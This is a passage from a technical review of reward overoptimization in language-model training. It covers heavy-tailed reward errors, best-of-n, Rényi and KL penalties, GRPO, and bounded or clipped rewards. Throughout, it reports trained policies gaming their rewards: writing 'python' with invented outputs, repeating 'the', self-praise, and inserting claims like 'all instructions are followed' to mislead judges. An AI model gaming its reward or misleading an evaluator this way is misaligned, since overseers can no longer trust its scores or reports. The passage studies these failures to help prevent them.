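Researchers can test the heavy-tail explanation directly by taking some score as the true reward $V$, adding an error $X$ from a distribution they choose, optimizing the sum and measuring $V$. Under best-of-n, heavy-tailed error makes the true reward rise and then fall back. The evidence for reinforcement learning is much weaker, because the published runs change other things along with the tail.

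### Best-of-n on simulated scores

Kwa and colleagues ran the simplest version, with random numbers in place of a language model. They drew $n$ independent pairs of $V$ and $X$, kept the pair with the highest sum and recorded its $V$. They did this 100 times for values of $n$ from 1 to 65,536.

The true reward had a standard deviation of 2 and was either normal or Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom. Student's t-distribution looks much like a normal distribution in the middle, but its tails fall off as a power and are heavier with fewer degrees of freedom. The error had a standard deviation of 1, except when it followed a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. With the other error distributions, the true reward therefore accounts for 80% of the proxy's variance in ordinary draws.

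| Error | True reward | Average true reward as $n$ grew |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Either | Rose throughout |
| Lognormal | Either | Rose, then declined from around $n=100$ to $1{,}000$ |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Either | Rose, then declined from around $n=100$ to $1{,}000$ |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Normal | Rose, then declined from around $n=100$ to $1{,}000$ |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Student-t | Reported peak near $n=100{,}000$ |
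| Lévy | Either | Never rose noticeably above zero |

The normal case can be checked by hand. The sum of $V$ and $X$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning proxy reward averages about 7.25. Four-fifths of that comes from the true reward, which therefore averages about 5.8. For $n=65{,}536$, the same calculation gives a true reward of about 7.7.

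To see why a heavy tail changes the outcome, compare the size that one draw in $n$ exceeds.

| $n$ | Normal true reward | Normal error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 65,536 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 24 |

Among 100 draws, a very good answer usually scores higher than a very overrated one. Among 1,000, the two score about the same. Among 65,536, an ordinary answer with an error of 24 scores highest. The decline should therefore start around $n=1{,}000$, roughly where it starts in the simulation.

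The same comparison explains the odd row of the results table. When the true reward is itself Student-t and the error has 5 degrees of freedom, the sizes at $n=65{,}536$ are about 13 for the true reward and 11 for the error, so selection still favors good answers. Kwa and colleagues describe a decline after the peak near 100,000, but their simulation can't have shown it because that is beyond their largest $n$. With a Lévy error of scale 1, by contrast, one draw in ten has an error above 63, so even taking the best of ten mostly selects the largest error.

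With only 100 trials, each average has a standard error of about 0.1 in the normal case and 0.2 once the winners are ordinary answers. The averages are precise enough to show a fall of several points, but not to locate the peak exactly.

These results make heavy-tailed error a more plausible explanation for what Gao and colleagues observed. The added error had only a quarter of the true reward's variance, yet the true reward peaked at 3.6 to 5.9 nats, well inside the range they measured. A modest amount of independent error could therefore have produced a visible decline in that range if its tail was heavy enough. But reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, can exploit an error only if something about the high-scoring answers carries over to new ones.

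### A reward for writing "the"

Kwa and colleagues also trained a real language model on a heavy-tailed reward. They used PPO on Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and treated the score from a reward model from the same source as the true reward. They added to this score a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the token "the" appeared in the answer. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit. The training software automatically adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Answers could be up to 256 tokens long, and the reward was not clipped.

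Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its answers contained very many instances of "the", and the proxy reward passed $10^9$. An answer of 256 tokens can hold at most 256 instances, so the added error must have grown steeply with the count. If the error were a power of the count, the exponent would have to be at least 3.7.

This outcome fits two different explanations. Suppose the base policy writes an answer containing only the word "the" with probability $e^{-1000}$, and the proxy reward for it is a billion. A policy that gives this answer once in 2,000 times has a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats from the base policy, and its average proxy reward is higher by 500,000. The other 1,999 answers are as good as before. In this case, the penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy, but the heavy tail still makes the proxy reward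 very large, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem allows. If the policy instead gives this answer half the time, the KL divergence is about 500 nats, and the reward has outweighed the penalty. Kwa and colleagues present two sample answers and the size of the proxy reward, but no curve of the true reward or the KL divergence, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

A more basic problem is that credit for writing "the" is also a bias. Every extra "the" raises the reward, so PPO can find the error in small steps. A bonus of one point per "the" would have a light tail and might well have pushed the policy in the same direction. The experiment has no such run for comparison, so it shows that PPO exploits a heavy-tailed bias but not how much the tail contributed. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the basic pattern can occur, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

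### Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested whether a different penalty copes better with a heavy tail. They replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

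As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At $\alpha=2$ it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so it ranks policies in the same order as the chi-squared divergence. Higher orders increase even more when a policy makes a rare answer common. Suppose a policy behaves like the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular answer that the base policy gives once in a million. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but its Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats at order 2 and 8.7 at order 10. Best-of-n never makes any answer more than $n$ times as likely, so its KL and order-2 divergences are similar. For $n=1{,}000$, they are 5.9 and 6.2 nats.

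Hölder's inequality gives a limit on the error for any order, similar to the chi-squared one:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|X|\;\le\; e^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_0|X|^{q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}.$$

The bound is useful only if the $q$-th moment of the error is finite. The earlier Pareto error has finite moments below order 3, so any $\alpha$ above 1.5 works. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $q$ grows to infinity, so the bound eventually fails for every power-law tail. Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for errors whose tail is no heavier than $2e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$, where a smaller $\theta$ allows a heavier tail. The proxy reward can then grow no faster than roughly $D_\alpha^{1/\theta}$.

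They also work out the best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence. Outside a degenerate case, it is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\;\propto\;\big(U(y)-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the threshold $t$ depends on the limit and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Compare an answer 1 point above the threshold with an answer 11 points above it. At order 2 the policy favours the higher-scoring answer by a factor of 11, and at order 10 by a factor of 1.3. Exponential reweighting with $\lambda=1$ favours it by a factor of 22,000.

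However, these limits on the proxy reward don't guarantee anything about the true reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude from a similar bound that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour when the reward has such a tail. That holds in the sense that the proxy reward can't explode. But an independent error with $\theta$ below 1 can still meet the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' thresholding theorem, in which case strong selection brings the true reward back to the base level while the proxy reward grows at a moderate rate.

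### Raising the reward to a power

For their experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model that they first fine-tuned on chat dialogues. They trained a small proxy reward model with half a billion parameters on human preference data and put its scores on a standard scale. Then they made the tail heavier by replacing each score $U$ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(U)\,|U|^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa\in\{1,6,8,10\}.$$

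If the original scores are normal, the upper tail with $\kappa=8$ falls off only like $e^{-x^{1/4}/2}$. The researchers optimized the resulting reward for up to 1,500 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt with each other, here in groups of four. A stronger reward model not used in training supplied the gold reward on 128 held-out prompts. The researchers fixed the penalty strength at $\beta=1$ and compared the KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders from 2 to 10.

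Under the KL penalty, with $\kappa$ above 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Under the Rényi penalties, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to rare extreme rewards, which they say dominate the updates while adding little to the KL divergence.

However, the power transform doesn't add any error. It keeps all answers in the same order, so it can't affect best-of-n. In the simulation, a new error lifts ordinary answers above good ones, but that doesn't happen here. The policy exploits mistakes that the small reward model already made, whatever their cause.

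The transform does change the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. With $\kappa=8$, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561, while $\beta$ remains 1. Moving from a score of 1 to a score of 2 used to offset 1 nat of KL divergence and now offsets 255. For answers with high scores, the penalty now has almost no effect. With a penalty that weak, ordinary overoptimization would be expected to make the gold reward collapse. The missing control is a run with $\kappa=1$ and a smaller $\beta$, taken to the same KL divergence. If the gold reward collapses there too, the heavy tail isn't needed to explain the collapse.

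The comparison between penalties has a similar weakness. For a given policy, the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases, so $\beta=1$ is a stricter penalty at order 2 than for KL, and stricter again at order 10. Policies under the Rényi penalties may have avoided the collapse by not going far enough to reach it. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection by plotting gold reward against proxy reward. Under the Rényi penalties, gold reward mostly rose with proxy reward over the observed range, so the comparison is fair at proxy rewards that the KL runs also reached.

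They report that the average of $e^{tU}$ at $t=-0.4$ went from 1.8 to 5.8 million when they applied the eighth power in a KL run. These figures on the tail need careful interpretation because a negative $t$ gives most weight to the lowest rewards, whereas overoptimization depends on the highest.

### What GRPO does to an extreme reward

There is a further doubt about whether the heavy tail ever reached the policy. In its standard form, GRPO doesn't use the reward $r_i$ of answer $i$ directly. It computes an advantage,

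$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers to the prompt, and makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Suppose four answers have rewards of $M$, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is $M/4$ and their standard deviation is $\sqrt3M/4$, so the advantage of the top answer is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, whether $M$ is ten or a billion. No set of four rewards can give more than that. If the software computes the standard deviation by dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$, the ceiling is 1.5. (Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, use both $\sqrt{G-1}$ and $\sqrt G-1/\sqrt G$ as ceilings, which give these two values.) Standardization thus turns any heavy-tailed reward into a bounded signal.

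The power transform would still have an effect, but it would make GRPO discourage the second-best answer almost as much as the worst. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. After the eighth-power transform, the rewards are 256, 1, 0 and −1, and the advantages are 1.73, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.59.

Zhang and colleagues describe a group-relative signal but don't say whether they divide by the standard deviation. If their training code does, their explanation can't be right as it stands, because the division caps the advantages and no single reward can dominate an update. Whether the power transform weakens the penalty then depends on where the code applies the penalty. A penalty added separately to the loss keeps its strength relative to the capped advantages, while one subtracted from the reward before standardizing becomes negligible next to a reward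 of 256.

### Noise that averages out

In a second construction, Zhang and colleagues did add error to the reward. They drew a value $Z$ from a Weibull distribution, for which $\Pr(Z>z)=e^{-(z/\eta)^k}$, subtracted the distribution's mean and added the result. The scale $\eta$ was an estimate of the reward's standard error, and the shape $k$ was 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, with smaller values giving heavier tails. The gold reward typically rose and levelled off at every shape.

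The paper reports that KL regularization was unstable under both constructions, but the Weibull runs it lists all use Rényi orders of 2 or more. Without a KL run for comparison, it is unclear whether the Rényi penalty prevented a collapse or whether KL would have avoided one too.

As described, the noise is a random draw with mean zero, not a fixed property of the answer, so it probably won't cause overoptimization. If the software makes a new draw each time it scores an answer, no answer has a lasting advantage, and every policy has the same average reward as it would without the noise. Drawing the noise once per answer and storing it would make little difference, because a policy that writes long answers hardly ever writes the same one twice. The noise makes training more erratic, and perhaps slower, but should not systematically push the policy towards worse answers.

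Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n scores each answer only once, so a lucky draw decides which answer is chosen even if the noise would average out over repeated scoring. The same Weibull noise could therefore ruin best-of-n while barely affecting reinforcement learning, so Kwa and colleagues' simulation doesn't conflict with the Weibull runs.

Lowering $k$ makes the tail heavier, but it also increases the standard deviation of the noise, from 4.5 times $\eta$ at $k=0.5$ to 1,900 times $\eta$ at $k=0.2$. If the heavier-tailed runs had gone worse, the larger noise would have been as good an explanation as the heavier tail.

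In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the heavy tail arise by itself. They trained a policy to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates, passing the token numbers to the reward model without the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the score of a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, it levelled off. This error is more natural than one produced by a power transform, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the tail either, because nonsense without a prompt is far outside the reward model's training data, so distribution shift is also present.

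### Errors that a policy can learn

More careful injection experiments come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with specific faults built in. Some faults were random, while others depended on the answer, for example a rule that accepts any answer containing the word "python". They then tested the trained models with a correct checker. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

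| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The untrained models solved 20.6% and 16.2%, so training on the "python" fault made them far worse. The trained models had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output.

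In this experiment, a bias is enough by itself to cause the collapse. No reward exceeds 1, so a heavy tail did not contribute to it. The checker also does not become less accurate on unfamiliar answers, because the rule about "python" is the same for every answer.

Egashira and colleagues also studied which biases lower the true reward. They measured how often a three-word phrase appears in the untrained model's answers, and how much better or worse than average the answers containing it are. OLMo wrote "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers, and these were somewhat worse than average. When the checker accepted any answer with this phrase, the model ended up repeating the prompt, with a true reward of 0.02. Answers containing "let me verify" were equally poor, but only 5.9% of answers contained it. When the checker accepted this phrase instead, the model never adopted it, and its true reward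 reached 0.89.

Other faults were hard to exploit. Accepting any answer whose length fell within a certain range mostly just slowed learning, because the models seldom produced answers of that length. The "python" fault did little harm when it worked only half the time, presumably because correct arithmetic soon earned more reward. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. An error's effect therefore depends on whether the policy comes across it often enough for training to reinforce it.

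Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. But random errors can still be harmful. In one set of experiments they cite, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72% on a mathematics test when training reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without the reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

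The way errors are grouped also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed 10% of test results while training Qwen3 8B to write programs, using four patterns that give an answer the same reward on average. The best validation score was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 when the results for all answers to a prompt were reversed together, and 0.854 when each test result was reversed separately. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per pattern, but the algebra supports them. Reversing a whole group with probability $p$ changes the sign of every advantage in it, so the average advantage is exactly $1-2p$ times the correct one. Separate reversals also change the group's standard deviation, so no such simple relation holds.

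Answers injected as errors may also turn out to be correct. Earlier work reported that training tolerates noisy data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes that result mainly to correct answers among those assumed to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi mention a data set built from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% of which were correct.

### A cleaner experiment

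A better experiment would start from a reward model's score as the true reward, as Kwa and colleagues did, so that the added error is the only error there is. Each answer $y$ then receives a fixed error,

$$X(y)=s\,Q\big(h(y)\big),$$

where $h(y)$ is a number that is uniform between 0 and 1 over the base policy's answers. The function $Q$ turns it into a draw from the chosen distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ sets the size. Scoring the same answer twice gives the same error, as with a real reward model.

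The choice of $h$ decides whether the policy can learn the error. For an unlearnable error, $h$ is a hash of the prompt and the answer, a number that changes completely if one letter changes. For a learnable error, $h$ is the answer's rank on a feature with no bearing on quality, such as the share of words that begin with a vowel. The answer must be ranked against the base policy's other answers to the same prompt, and only against those with similar true reward if the feature turns out to correlate with quality. Both versions of the error then have the same tail and are independent of the true reward under the base policy.

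Best-of-n depends only on how $V$ and $X$ are distributed over the base policy's answers, so the learnable and unlearnable versions must produce the same curve. Comparing the two curves therefore checks the software with almost no extra work. Best-of-n also takes little compute to test. Once the researchers have scored a large set of answers for each prompt, they can try any number of error distributions by adding errors to those scores. Only the reinforcement-learning runs need new training.

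The error distributions should have equal variance, unlike the Weibull noise, and a second set of runs could match their median absolute error instead. Equal variance alone isn't quite a fair match, because a heavy-tailed error puts much of its variance into rare extremes and is typically smaller than a normal error. At variance 1, the median absolute error is 0.67 for a normal distribution and 0.44 for a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. If heavy-tailed error does more damage in both sets of runs, the tail is responsible.

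The reinforcement-learning algorithm must preserve the size of extreme rewards, so it can't divide rewards by their standard deviation within small groups. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. Researchers should also report the largest error in each run. Zhang and colleagues' 1,500 steps produced between 12,000 and 48,000 answers, depending on whether their batch size of 8 counts answers or prompts. An unlearnable error that affects one answer in a million would probably never have come up.

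Finally, some runs should train the policy on the error alone. If the error is unlearnable, the policy has nothing to learn, so its true reward should stay near the base level. If the true reward falls, the cause is unstable training, such as a few huge rewards pushing the policy in arbitrary directions. The same fall in a run with the full reward would then be poor evidence of overoptimization.

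The error-only run is a necessary control because training on pure noise doesn't always leave a model unchanged. Researchers disagree about how much random rewards help or harm mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues trained models on coin-flip rewards and found improvements in several model families. They also found that the usual limit on how far one update can raise a word's probability makes the policy's answers less varied, even when the reward carries no information. The result of the error-only run can't simply be subtracted from the main result, because the true reward in the main run may repair some of the damage. When the error depends on a feature the policy can learn, the error-only run measures how much quality the policy loses by pursuing that feature. The last control is a run on the true reward alone, where any drop in quality is caused by the training procedure.

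The theory and the RLVR results suggest what to expect.

| Added error | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Light tail, unlearnable | True reward keeps rising | True reward rises, perhaps more slowly |
| Heavy tail, unlearnable | True reward rises, then returns to the base level | Falls only if training is unstable or the policy memorizes particular answers |
| Light tail, learnable | Same as light tail, unlearnable | Falls if pursuing the feature costs quality |
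| Heavy tail, learnable | Same as heavy tail, unlearnable | Falls at a lower KL divergence than with a light tail |

The predictions for heavy-tailed error under reinforcement learning are uncertain, and no published run has tested them cleanly. If heavy-tailed error that the policy can't learn is harmless under reinforcement learning, it can't by itself explain Gao and colleagues' results, because their gold reward fell under reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n. In that case, their proxy models' errors would have to follow features that the policy could learn.

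## Does overoptimization persist when the reward is bounded?

Bounding the reward removes its heavy tail. If the gold reward still falls when the proxy reward has a fixed maximum, then enormous rewards are not necessary for overoptimization. It often does fall. With checklist-based rewards, which never exceed 1, and with some clipped or squashed reward-model scores, the gold reward has clearly risen and then fallen. But a bound limits only the size of the errors. Most bounds leave the ranking of answers unchanged, so a rare error can still do harm by ranking a poor answer above a good one.

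### Ways to bound a reward

Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, and usually every score below a floor with the floor. Squashing passes the score through a smooth increasing function with finite limits, such as the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Other rewards are bounded by construction. A rubric, for example, is a checklist for one prompt, and a language model acting as a judge decides which criteria an answer meets. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

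$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The bound has to apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that putting a sigmoid around the policy's average reward makes overoptimization worse. Once the average is close to the limit, the policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by improving its answers, so rare, enormous errors are again the way to get reward with the least divergence.

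Squashing the reward preserves the ranking of the answers, so it cannot change which answer best-of-n selects. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves this for scores without ties. Clipping creates ties, so it can change which answer best-of-n selects. In reinforcement learning, squashing can have an effect only by changing the sizes of the rewards, like the power transform that Zhang and colleagues used.

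Optimizing a bounded reward can closely match best-of-n. *InfAlign* (2024) defines a calibrated reward as the fraction $u$ of the base policy's answers that a given answer outscores. Under the base policy, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so this reward has no tail. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy gives $u$ a density proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. For small $\beta$, this is almost the same as best-of-n with $n=1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 3.61 nats, compared with 3.62 for best-of-100.

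So if the gold reward falls under best-of-n, it will also fall under an exactly optimized calibrated reward once the penalty is weak enough. This is true whatever caused the fall, including a heavy tail in the original scores.

### What a bound rules out

A bound does rule out Kwa and colleagues' KL result, in which a policy earns an enormous proxy reward at almost no KL divergence. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives

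$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_0[U]\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)/2}.$$

A policy within 0.02 nats of the base policy can therefore gain at most 0.1.

Even a bounded error can have rare values many standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the error is 1 for some exploit that the base policy produces with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the exploit lies about $1/\sqrt p$ standard deviations above the mean, or 1,000 if its probability is one in a million. Kwa and colleagues note that a language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so every reward is technically bounded. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes its large values well.

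(Terminology varies here. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls a bounded reward heavy-tailed when many answers score near the maximum. By that definition, a one-in-a-million exploit is a sign of a light tail.)

Whether the exploit takes over depends on the penalty. If every other answer has a reward of 0, the exact optimum produces the exploit with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

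For $p=10^{-6}$ this is 2% at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.8% at $\beta=0.05$. An exploit this rare would probably never turn up in real training unless partial versions of it also earned some reward.

If overoptimization persists when the reward is bounded, huge rewards overwhelming the KL penalty cannot be the cause, but rare overscored answers still could be. To rule those out too, an experiment has to show that the errors are common, or that the policy ends up worse than the base policy for reasons other than unstable training.

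### Checklist rewards

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of gold reward rising and then falling under a bounded reward. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate benchmark with its own rubrics. Both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and the stronger model's score serves as the gold reward.

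On the medical task, the gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science task, the gold reward peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points to about 46% by step 600. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

| Model | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
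|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The training judge's errors were nearly all in one direction. At step 600, it accepted 43% of all science criteria when the gold judge rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 0.1%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Each result comes from a single run, and the gold judge is itself a model. A constant bias in the gold judge could not make its score fall, as Yang and colleagues note, but a bias that grew as the answers changed could.

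GRPO can keep pushing the policy even when the reward is near its ceiling, because it standardizes rewards within each group of answers. Between steps 400 and 600, the 8B model's reward on the training prompts averaged 98% on the medical task and 95% on the science task. Even then, if one of 16 answers to a prompt meets a single criterion that the other 15 miss, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$, however few points the criterion is worth.

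Large errors at the end of training don't show whether such errors were common at the start, because optimization selects for errors of any kind. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by measuring errors before training. It compared two possible judges with a panel of three stronger models on answers from the base policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, compared with 5.5% and 2.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. The weaker judge's wrongful acceptances were therefore already common before training.

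The researchers then trained one policy with each judge, keeping everything else the same. When the policy was trained on medical questions with the weaker judge, its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score kept rising, to 0.316. Both rewards had the same limits, so the difference came from the judge's accuracy. The weaker judge made the same kinds of mistakes throughout training, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. This looks more like bias than distribution shift, although a judge can make the same kinds of mistakes more often on unfamiliar answers.

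Even when the judge was accurate, the rubrics left out some of what makes an answer good. On the medical task, when the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the base policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the base policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% for being correct or avoiding something. Whether this run counts as overoptimization depends on whether the gold reward is the panel's judgement with the rubrics or without them.

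Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on a proxy reward with a known error. The reward was a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tested four features on each of two tasks. In six of the eight settings, the proxy reward kept rising while the rubric score alone fell or stalled. In the other two, the policy never adopted the feature, which the researchers attribute to its rarity.

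Training with a bonus could leave the model worse than it started. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without a bonus, and 23.7% after training with the self-praise bonus. The run without a bonus improved, so training alone did not cause the drop. The size of the bonus had a limited effect. A larger bonus made the policy start exploiting the feature sooner, but in the setting that rewarded a particular format, the format's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. This weak dependence on size is partly expected, because GRPO rescales rewards.

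*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a rubric reward that is 1 when an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. In early runs the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The developers stopped this by improving the judge and adding two criteria that check for such tricks.

### Clipped and squashed reward-model scores

Checklist experiments have no unbounded version of the same reward for comparison, but *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes one. They trained Gemma2-2B using PPO with $\beta=0.005$ on a single reward model's scores, transformed in various ways. They used DeepSeek-V3 instead of a gold reward to compare the policy's answers with the base policy's. The table shows the results after one pass through the training data. The win rates allow for differences in length, and the last column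 is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, where the base policy scored 4.56.

| Reward | Limits | Win rate against base policy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | None | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the mean | Both sides | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
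| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | Upper limit only | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Centring means subtracting the score of one or more of the base policy's answers to the same prompt. (The log-sigmoid version subtracts a high percentile of those scores. It comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), which justifies it by diminishing returns, since a good answer gains less from further improvement than a poor one.)

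The clipped run is the strongest evidence against the heavy-tail explanation. No answer could score more than one standard deviation above the mean, yet the policy did as badly as with the raw score. However, the limits depended on the mean, so they could rise along with the policy's scores. Fu and colleagues also tried fixed ceilings, and lower ones gave better win rates, but this doesn't single out heavy tails because a low enough cap prevents overoptimization from any cause.

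The success of the minimum–maximum rescaling is harder to attribute to the bounds it imposes. The rescaling is linear, so an extreme score remains just as extreme relative to the others. Dividing the reward by its range $R$ has the same effect on the objective as multiplying $\beta$ by $R$. If the scores spanned 20 points, the effective $\beta$ would have been 0.1 instead of 0.005. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score also improved the win rate.

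The sigmoid strengthens the penalty in a similar way. Its slope falls from 0.25 at zero to about 0.045 at 3, so the effective penalty on the raw score rises from 0.02 at first to 0.11 once the policy scores 3 points above the base policy. As with the power transform, runs should be compared at the same KL divergence.

Bounding the reward did not always prevent overoptimization. Minimum–maximum rescaling did well at first, but its win rate declined during a second pass through the data, while the sigmoid's held up. A steeper sigmoid centred 3 points higher led to overoptimization within the first pass, though it too stays between 0 and 1. The difference seems to be where each function is steep. The reward model's predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements only up to a predicted win rate of about 80%, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the base policy's, hardly an extreme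 one. The shifted sigmoid gives almost no reward below that level, so nearly all its incentive lies where the scores are unreliable.

In PPO, very large rewards also destabilize the training of the critic, a second network that predicts future reward. With Gemma2-9B on another dataset, both the proxy reward and the win rate had collapsed by the end of the raw-reward run. Overoptimization would have raised the proxy reward, so some of the benefit of bounding the reward comes from preventing a training failure.

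The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. With the raw reward, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy reward kept rising. This happened even though no advantage could exceed 2 with groups of five answers. With the sigmoid, the win rate and proxy reward diverged less, and the win rate ended near 0.62. Qwen3-4B's win rate showed no lasting fall with either reward and finished slightly higher with the raw one.

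### What clipping throws away

A ceiling on the reward can also make a bias worse. Suppose a correct answer earns 4 points and cautious wording earns 1. With a ceiling of 1, a wrong but cautious answer scores the same as a correct, confident one, so the policy can earn the maximum by hedging, which is easier than answering correctly.

In a similar experiment, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (*Discretizing Reward Models*, 2026) trained reward models on preference pairs in which either correctness or hedged wording decided the winner. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against these reward models with GRPO, three times for each condition. With the raw reward, correctness improved at first and then declined. Clipping the most extreme fifth of the scores worked well when hedging decided 10% of the pairs, but failed badly when it decided 20%. The researchers suggest that clipping removed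 reward for correctness instead of limiting reward for hedging.

Grouping answers with similar scores and giving each group a whole-number reward worked better. These rewards are also bounded, since there can't be more groups than answers, but the grouping removes small score differences and keeps large ones. Hedging earned less reward, and correctness did not drop.

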